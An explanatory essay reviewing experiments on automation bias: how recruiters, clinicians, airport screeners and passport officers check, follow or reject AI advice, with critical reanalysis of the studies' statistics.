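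A doctor who treats patients as the labels suggest also collects less of the evidence that could prove the labels wrong. With the effective drug, physicians left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The evidence would be even harder to collect on a real ward, where the outcome may come weeks later or reach a different doctor.

### The cost of checking

Looking for errors takes effort, and the more accurate a system is, the fewer errors there are to find. Suppose a nurse spends three minutes checking each piece of advice and catches every mistake. On average, she finds one mistake per hour if the system is right 95 per cent of the time, but only one every five hours if it is right 99 per cent of the time.

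In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this tension mathematically. A person sees the AI's output and checks only if enough doubt remains. Suppose she dislikes the effort of checking as much as a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and checking always leads to the right answer. If the AI's output leaves a 25 per cent chance of error, she checks and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves an 8 per cent chance of error, she accepts its answer and is wrong 8 per cent of the time, so the better AI leads to more mistakes.

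This person is not careless by her own standards, because checking would be more trouble for her than the mistakes are. But when a mistake harms a patient or a job applicant instead, her standards may be too low. The quality of the decisions also depends on how good the check is. If checking often fails to produce the right answer, a very accurate AI can lead to better decisions even though nobody checks it.

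Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview. They had to pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he could check their choices against the scores. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or nearly all of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications and learned after each whether they had been right. The results below are for the other 32.

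| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, a large and statistically significant difference. They were also correct more often by one percentage point, but that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, they scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gain from the weaker AI came mostly from recruiters with more hiring experience.

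Some accounts of the experiment claim much more than it found. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those without AI, though that difference could also be chance. The experiment shows that people check a better system less, but not that a good system made recruiters worse than they were alone.

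We can use the table to estimate roughly how well the recruiters told right advice from wrong. By this estimate, they rejected nearly all of the weaker AI's wrong recommendations and about 31 per cent of its correct ones. With the 85 per cent AI, they rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and 22 per cent of the correct ones. This fits the idea that the weaker AI kept people alert, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot.

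The recruiters with the weaker AI were alert, but no more accurate than the AI itself. In a hundred applications, they corrected about 24 of its errors and replaced about 23 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI corrected about 8 errors and added about 18. Collins points out that this second group would have been right 85 per cent of the time by accepting every recommendation, so they were arguably too alert. He also doubts that the reported accuracy explains the difference in behaviour between the groups, because the instructions described the better AI more favourably and mentioned "a few" mistakes rather than "some".

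### The cost of saying no

Disagreeing with a system can also create work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that a supposed AI had copied from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to enter the correct ones. Hospital software creates a similar burden when a doctor can accept a recommendation with one click but must type a reason to reject it.

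Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They therefore missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues say the extra work reduced engagement, but the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that people became more reluctant to object, whether or not they had good reason to. A hospital that removed the extra work could expect its staff to catch more errors but also to reject more correct advice.

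Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. They were also more accurate overall, in a test where four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. Suppose scepticism leads people to reject ten more of every hundred wrong figures and ten more of every hundred correct ones. Accuracy then rises by about 1.4 percentage points if four in seven figures are wrong, but falls by 9 points if one in twenty is wrong. An employer who chose sceptical staff because of this experiment might therefore get worse decisions when using a reliable system.

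People's stated views also do not always predict what they do. In Vinas and colleagues' study, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they found the labels explained how much they followed the labels, although the sample was much smaller than Beck's.

Two other measures that might have kept people alert had no effect in the annotation experiment. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, which made no difference to how they treated later ones. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, knew from the instructions how often their AI was wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not raise accuracy either, but it was only 75 pence and most people had no chance of getting it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger reward would work.

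### Do explanations reveal errors?

An explanation should help if it shows that a prediction rests on something irrelevant. If an AI predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and the explanation highlights an area outside the lungs, the doctor has good reason to doubt the prediction.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model, one that makes the same kind of error for a whole group of patients. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Explanations accompanied the AI's predictions for 226 clinicians, while 231 saw the predictions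 alone (The Hospitalist). Two of the nine cases came without AI, to provide a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points (Patient Safety Learning, 2023). Explanations did not reduce this loss, just as annotations did not protect the nurses in Ohio State's experiment. The baseline is the accuracy of unaided clinicians, so the 11.3-point drop is a direct measure of harm.

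As in the nurse experiment, this harm could be missed in an average. If these effects held, overall accuracy would fall only once the bias affected more than about 28 per cent of patients.

Newer evidence gives little reason to expect highlighted images to help more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with an added image showing which areas had influenced those predictions. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 per cent, but the last increase was not statistically significant. These averages don't show how the surgeons did when the AI was wrong, and some of the improvement may come from seeing the scans again.

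The review rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight, with 118 participants who were not experts, found that explanations showing how an image would have to change to get a different prediction scored better than two alternatives on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Trust is also a poor measure of success here, because an explanation that increases trust in a wrong prediction does harm. A fluent explanation from a chatbot may have this effect.

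Doctors who like an explanation may not look at it much. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where physicians looked during the simulated sepsis treatments. The screen showed the recommended doses and four explanations, including the patient data that had mattered most and the predicted change in the risk of death. Eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings for 19 of the 38 physicians.

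The 19 physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample is too small to establish or rule out a real difference. The physicians rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how often they looked at them. A hospital therefore cannot learn whether its doctors use explanations by asking whether they find them useful.

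Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart any more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They may not have needed to, because each had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, which made an extreme recommendation stand out. The experiment is therefore a weak test of explanations, which should matter most when an error is too small to stand out. The finding also suggests that the physicians mostly caught errors by comparing the advice with their own judgement, which someone who sees the AI's answer first can't do in the same way.

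In experiments where people solved mazes with a simulated AI, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answers easy to check. Anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it runs into a wall. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows the doctor where to look, but she still has to read the image and decide what the patch means, which is most of the work she would have done without the AI.

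In the earlier example, a nurse checking a 95 per cent accurate system would find a mistake about once an hour. If an explanation cut each check from three minutes to twenty seconds, she would find one about every seven minutes and have a much better reason to keep checking. But experiments with mazes and online volunteers are very different from hospital work, and few medical predictions have an explanation that makes a mistake so easy to see.

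In the annotation experiment, participants caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit, which they could check directly against the table, and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the figures that broke one of the rules for what to count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

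Participants who don't understand the rules can also mistake a correct figure for an error. For one company, the AI's figure was correct, but participants had to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21 per cent judged it correctly.

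## Does experience protect?

Experts can check advice against their own knowledge. In the greenhouse gas experiment, online workers missed most of the figures that broke a counting rule. An accountant who applies such rules every day would presumably have caught more. A nurse who has watched hundreds of patients deteriorate should also be harder to mislead than a first-year student when a patient is labeled "low risk". If so, hospitals could limit the harm from wrong advice by giving AI tools to their most experienced staff.

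The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's study relied less on the AI's numbers, but they may have resisted good predictions as much as bad ones. To find out whether experience protects against wrong predictions, researchers have to give wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience and know how well each group does without AI.

### Mammograms with a wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

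| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Difference (points) | 59.9 | 56.5 | 36.8 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Of the 12 images with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced readers between five and six. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the other two groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which can send healthy women for needless tests. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of work, and Dratsch was surprised that wrong suggestions affected them at all.

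The ten correct suggestions at the start gave readers good reason to trust the system. Someone who starts out considering every level of accuracy equally likely, then sees ten correct answers out of ten, should give the next one about a 92 per cent chance of being right. But only 70 per cent of the later suggestions were right. A system with that accuracy would get its first ten cases right less than 3 per cent of the time, so the opening run made the supposed AI look much better than it was.

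The many errors that followed had the opposite effect, because they gave readers repeated chances to become suspicious. Very experienced readers could recognise more of the errors, so they probably became suspicious sooner. In a clinic where one suggestion in fifty is wrong, they would see far fewer errors, and their experience might protect them less than it did here.

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings. If their doubt was justified, they were right to give the AI more weight, and part of the difference between the groups was reasonable.

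Very experienced readers did better on the 12 images, but the experiment can't show whether they resisted the wrong suggestions or are simply better at reading mammograms, since nobody rated these mammograms without suggestions.

### Ear infections: the same loss from a higher start

A Swedish experiment by Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 primary care physicians and medical students first without AI and then with it. They saw 21 photographs of eardrums and had 30 seconds per image to decide whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum, or had an acute infection, which is the diagnosis that may call for antibiotics. Immediately afterwards, they judged the same images in a new order, this time with probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three images.

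| Share of images judged correctly | Students | Up to 5 years' work | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| AI right: alone | 69% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| AI right: with AI | 83% | 81% | 83% | 87% |
| AI wrong: alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| AI wrong: with AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |

Hedman and colleagues found that wrong AI advice hurt the most experienced physicians about as much as it hurt students. Compared with their own unaided answers, students lost 18 points of accuracy and the most experienced physicians lost 20. The physicians were still more accurate under wrong advice because they had started from a higher level. If Hedman and colleagues had tested people only with the AI, as Dratsch and colleagues did, experience would have seemed protective, because the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice was 66 points for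 students and 51 points for the most experienced physicians.

Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the AI misled less experienced physicians more often. They divided the number of right answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept. The result was 0.9 for the most experienced physicians and 1.2 for the least experienced, which means that they gave up about 47 and 55 per cent of their right answers respectively. But the most experienced had more right answers to give up. In a hundred judgements with wrong advice, they would abandon about 26 of 56 right answers, and the least experienced about 22 of 40. Experience can therefore make a person less likely to abandon a right answer without reducing the number of mistakes that wrong advice causes.

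These figures are rough because they come from only three images and 34 highly experienced physicians. They also include the effect of a second look, since participants switched to a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time even when their first answer and the AI were both right.

### Skin disease and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger protection. The study was released as a preprint before *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In the study, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians, with six years of practice on average, listed up to three diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Everyone judged 12 images, with and without an AI model's prediction. Depending on the group, the prediction came alone,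 with a heat map, with similar images, or with reasons written by a chatbot.

Lay people were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with AI. The AI was right about ten of their images and wrong about two, and its effect differed sharply between them:

| What lay people saw | Change when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
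| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a chatbot's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The chatbot's reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The AI would have to be right in about 63 per cent of cases for the gains from its right predictions to offset the losses from its wrong ones, or about 61 per cent if a chatbot gave reasons for the predictions. The reasons therefore did almost nothing to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

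Wrong predictions had no measurable effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu says in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, the diagnosis they listed first was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, copying every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most 11.5 percentage points. Lay people could lose several times as much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one follows wrong advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

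The physicians also left much of the correct advice unused. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of their cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right in only 33 per cent. The share of their lists of possible diagnoses that included the right one rose from 16 to about 60 per cent, so many physicians added the AI's suggestion without putting it first. This caution limits the harm from wrong advice even when physicians can't tell that it is wrong. Physicians were better at knowing when they were right if they saw the chatbot's reasons. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was then 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

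Lay people and physicians had different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The share of "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among the students (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 13).

But this definition also includes people who ignore the AI. Someone who is right 11.5 per cent of the time and never looks at the predictions has a 78 per cent chance of getting two particular images wrong. If those are the two that the AI got wrong, she counts as deferential as long as she gets another image right. Zewe reports that the most deferential users were the weakest without AI, which follows partly from the definition.

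Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some gave their own answer first, while others saw the AI's from the start and later reconsidered the image with it hidden. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that even physicians deferred more when the AI came first, especially with a chatbot's explanation. In that condition, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI first. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

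Among lay people, the share who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 points when the AI's prediction came first, but the increase was not statistically significant. According to the preprint's abstract, both groups also did worse with wrong predictions when the AI came first, but overall final accuracy was about the same in either order. These results modestly support a decide-first workflow and suggest that physicians need one too.

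### Errors that an expert can recognise

Experience seems to help most when the AI makes a mistake that specialists have learned to recognise. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Some of the AI's false alarms were harmless variations in anatomy, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches off, or an artery that splits and rejoins.

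Without AI, the three groups of readers were about equally good at dismissing these places. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable, moderately experienced readers 18, and very experienced readers 19. With the AI's false alarms on the screen, the number fell to 7 for inexperienced readers and 14 for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Since the groups started at about the same level, differences in unaided skill can't explain this result, though they might explain Dratsch's.

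However, the nine readers were split into three groups of three, so one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could change the result considerably. The result also concerns false marks, and knowing which variants are harmless helps a specialist less when the AI misses a real aneurysm.

Even less evidence supports a result on autism diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines behaviours relevant to autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right two-thirds of the time, while trainees were never right.

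Judging by the percentages in the preprint, these results come from only ten decisions. Trained clinicians made six of them and got four right, while trainees made four and got none right. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Trained clinicians were right less often when the software was right (9 of 16 decisions), so they may have paid little attention to it in either case. That would have protected them from its wrong suggestions but also kept them from benefiting from its correct ones.

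### Correct advice that experts reject

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, documented this cost in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In one arm of their trial, 22 endoscopists judged videos of the gullet first without AI and then with it. The researchers classed four of them as experts because of their experience with the condition. Their counts give these results:

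| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Corrected a wrong answer after correct advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |

Experts and non-experts gave up right answers at almost the same rate when the AI was wrong. Experts accepted fewer of the AI's corrections, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI was right in 85 per cent of these judgements, so both groups would have done better by following it every time. When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often had no specific reason and said that it "did not feel right".

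Roser and colleagues suspect algorithm aversion among the experts, partly because experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the right one. Experts did this five times and non-experts six, although there were far fewer experts. But distrusting a machine is no reason to abandon an answer that it confirms. A second look at an ambiguous video explains these changes at least as well. The experts' low acceptance of the AI's corrections is better evidence of aversion, because in those cases they had to choose between their own wrong answer and the AI's right one.

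Larger studies also find little relationship between experience and who benefits from AI. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that experience poorly predicted how much AI helped them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found practically no correlation (−0.08) between the experience of 61 dermatologists and how much more accurate they became when the AI's predictions came with explanations.

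This is less surprising given how loosely experience is connected with accuracy. In the ear infection study, students working without AI classified about 64 per cent of the images correctly, slightly more than physicians with up to five years of work (61 per cent). The Barrett's experts were only about 3 points more accurate than the other participants. If years of work barely predict how accurate people are alone, there is little reason to expect them to predict how well people spot a machine's errors.

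Skilled readers can even lose more than weak ones. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found that detection software for mammograms hindered the best readers on cancers that were hard to find. Suppose an excellent radiologist finds 60 of 100 such cancers alone and a weaker one finds 20. If the software marks none of the 100, and each radiologist drops a quarter of her correct suspicions, the excellent reader misses 15 more cancers and the weaker one 5 more. Both are equally easy to sway, but the excellent reader loses more because she had more correct suspicions to drop. This helps explain why Xu's physicians, with their low starting accuracy, appeared so resilient.

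Hospitals therefore can't assume that a tool is safe because only senior staff will use it. Seniority is most reassuring when the staff are demonstrably better at the task when working alone and know the tool's typical errors. A hospital would have to test both conditions with its own staff and tool.

### After the AI is switched off

Any protection that experience gives may also wear off as people use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, measuring the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that all of the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals then introduced an AI system that flags adenomas on screen during the examination, but it was available only on some days.

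In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, a drop of about a fifth. The AI was off during these procedures, so it gave no wrong advice. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also notice fewer of those the AI misses when she uses it.

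The study compared two periods and had no group of similar doctors who never received AI. Other changes between the periods, such as in the patients' ages or the number of examinations per day, could therefore have contributed. The doctors may also have used the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving patients with fewer adenomas for the examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats before-and-after studies like this one as a source of hypotheses and concludes that existing research does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

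Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to unlearn something after 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make clinicians less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. A doctor used to seeing flags on the screen may search less carefully when the AI is off. Attention could recover within days once doctors know about the problem, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. Researchers could test which it is by withdrawing the AI for several months and measuring how quickly detection improves.

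A shorter test in the Barrett's trial found no such drop. Endoscopists in its other arm judged videos first with AI and then without it, and became less confident but no less accurate. But they had already seen the same videos with the AI's markings, and one round of videos is much less exposure than three months of daily use.

AI could still improve detection overall even if doctors became worse at finding adenomas without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites two randomised trials in which similar software raised the share of colonoscopies with a detected adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in the first and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in the second. The gain in the first trial was mostly in adenomas under 10 millimetres. If gains of 9 to 14 points also held in Poland, average detection would rise as long as doctors used the AI in more than about 30 to 40 per cent of examinations. Patients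 examined without it would still be worse off than before the hospital bought it.

The decline would also distort later comparisons. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 35 per cent of colonoscopies. The AI seems to add 12.6 percentage points compared with the 22.4 per cent they find without it after three months, but only 6.6 points compared with the 28.4 per cent they found before they started using it. An unaided baseline should therefore come from before people start using the system, or from comparable people who don't use it.

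Loss of skill is easier to demonstrate over longer periods. In a 2018 study, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues followed accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire some of its skills. Scientific American describes a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The quiz came right after a single task, so it doesn't show what the engineers would know after a year of work. But experts need to be able to find errors to resist wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists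 in Dratsch's experiment learned to read mammograms long before today's AI tools existed, and the next generation may not learn as much from 15 years of work alongside such tools.

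## False alarms, misses and rejected advice in security and military work

An airport screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb in a passenger's bag. Many airports use software that draws a red frame around anything on the X-ray that might be an explosive, and nearly all of these frames surround something harmless.

False alarms and misses damage judgement in different ways. A screener who checks an object the software has framed and finds a jar of honey learns that the alarm was false, and after a few hundred such alarms she may dismiss a true one. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. When the software misses a bomb, no frame appears, so nothing prompts her to look again. If she passes the bag too, nobody may ever discover the error, in which case she can't learn from it. Researchers separately measure *compliance*, how often a person acts on an alarm, and *reliance*,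 how often she passes a case with no alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Airports project images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags, and testers carry dummy bombs through checkpoints. According to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, these tests mean that 1 to 2 per cent of the images a screener sees contain a simulated explosive. The table uses the lower figure to compare the detector that CASRA described as state of the art with a hypothetical better one.

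| Per 10,000 bags, 100 with explosives | Finds 86%, false alarms on 20% | Finds 90%, false alarms on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 86 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 4% | 15% |
| Explosives without an alarm | 14 | 10 |
| Share of bags without an alarm that hold explosives | 0.18% | 0.11% |

If a share π of bags contain explosives, and the detector flags a share h of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is true is

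πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

The first detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to below 0.9 per cent for half of its alarms to be true. Real bombs are far rarer than the simulated ones. If one bag in a million held a bomb, even the better detector would give about 55,000 false alarms for each true one.

With the first detector, a screener who ignored every alarm would be right about 96 per cent of the time, and one who assumed that every bag without an alarm was safe would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. Experience would seem to justify both habits. But an alarm can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. If the bomb is real, it is worth opening 24 bags to find it.

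### Screeners who dismiss true alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 airport screeners a simulated X-ray task with one of three detectors. CASRA's account of the experiment gives these figures:

| Detector finds | False alarms | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
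|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were true. They acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, but with the first detector they still ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Bare explosives have no wires, battery or detonator, and often look like any other organic matter. Screeners recognised complete bombs much more easily, finding 79 to 88 per cent of them even though the weakest detector flagged only 21 per cent.

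A screener who dismisses a true alarm misses a bomb that she would probably also have missed without the detector. CASRA reports that the two more reliable detectors greatly improved the detection of bare explosives, despite the ignored alarms. The cry-wolf effect therefore mostly wastes the detector's help, whereas following wrong advice can replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. The screeners also cleared most of the false alarms, which is why a person checks them, since searching every fifth bag by hand would soon cause very long queues.

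Explosives were more common in this experiment than at a checkpoint, so the share of alarms that were true was much higher than the 4 per cent calculated above. If screeners comply less as that share falls, they would ignore even more true alarms at work. But the experiment did not test shares that low, and screeners may well respond to some alarms however rarely they are true.

### Bombs without a frame

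In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) also looked at misses. (Huegli and Hügli are the same researcher.) They tested 98 professional screeners on 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb built into a laptop or another electrical device. The detector flagged 12 of the 16, along with 34 harmless images. Two groups had the detector. One saw the devices in separate trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags, where they are harder to inspect. A third group saw them in trays and had no detector. Screeners with the detector knew its hit and false alarm rates and had practised with feedback.

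| With the detector | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm missed | 60% | 82% |
| Harmless images without an alarm passed | 91% | 97% |

These rates imply that screeners found a little over half of the bombs in trays and about 39 per cent of those in bags, while the detector alone flagged 75 per cent. If screeners had stopped every flagged item as well as the unflagged bombs they noticed themselves, they would have caught about 85 per cent of the bombs in trays and 80 per cent of those in bags. Difficult images made screeners ignore more true alarms and miss more unflagged bombs. A screener who can't judge an image herself can't tell whether the detector was right to raise an alarm or to raise none.

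Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unflagged bombs because they relied too much on the detector, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Screeners without a detector found fewer of the bombs in trays than screeners with one, so they must have missed about half or more without any software to rely on. The 60 per cent may therefore mostly reflect how hard these bombs are to see. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to compare both groups on the same four unflagged bombs, as Alberdi and colleagues did with unmarked cancers. Huegli's experiment had no unaided group for devices in bags.

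Screeners coped much better with missing alarms when the bombs were easier to recognise. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), the detector again flagged three-quarters of the bombs, but 99 professional screeners found between 90 and 93 per cent of all the bombs. Even if they acted on every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs the detector missed.

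This later experiment mainly tested whether an alarm in the wrong place makes screeners miss a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Every screener received 32 incorrect alarms. In one group, these appeared only on harmless bags. In a second group, they appeared only on bags that held a gun or a knife outside the alarm's frame, and a third group received half of each kind. Screeners found about 8 per cent fewer knives when some or all of the incorrect alarms were on bags with weapons. Detection of guns, which are larger and easier to spot, did not differ significantly between the first two groups.

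A false alarm can thus also cause a miss. The detector gave advice only about explosives, but its frame either drew screeners' attention away from knives or led them to stop searching once they had dealt with the alarm. Alberdi's mammogram readers had a similar problem when the computer marked the wrong part of a breast. The effect on finding knives was small, and the experiment had no group without a detector, so the 8 per cent figure comes from comparing one kind of incorrect alarm with another. Screeners may also have been unusually watchful, because nearly a quarter of the images contained a weapon or a bomb.

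### Faces on a candidate list

Passport offices use face recognition to catch people who apply under a false name. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes how this works in Australia. The software compares an applicant's photograph with all existing passport photographs and returns a list of the closest matches. A staff member then checks whether any of them shows the applicant. Everyone on the list is a false match if the applicant is honest; otherwise, the list may contain one true match among several lookalikes.

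Most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, and working in a passport office does not make them good at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent photographs. They were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but neither length of service nor training explained why.

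People still make many errors when software selects the possible matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants who checked candidate lists made errors on more than half of the adult faces and over 60 per cent of the children's. Officers who used the system every day again did no better than students. This is the closest evidence on professionals who see wrong algorithmic matches, but it can't show that the software made them worse, because nobody can search a whole passport database by eye for comparison. The software also selects lookalikes, which are much harder to tell apart than two random strangers.

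Experiments that measure the effect of wrong matches have used lay people. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants first decided alone whether a pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but on the six pairs the system got wrong, it fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level, depending on the viewing time.

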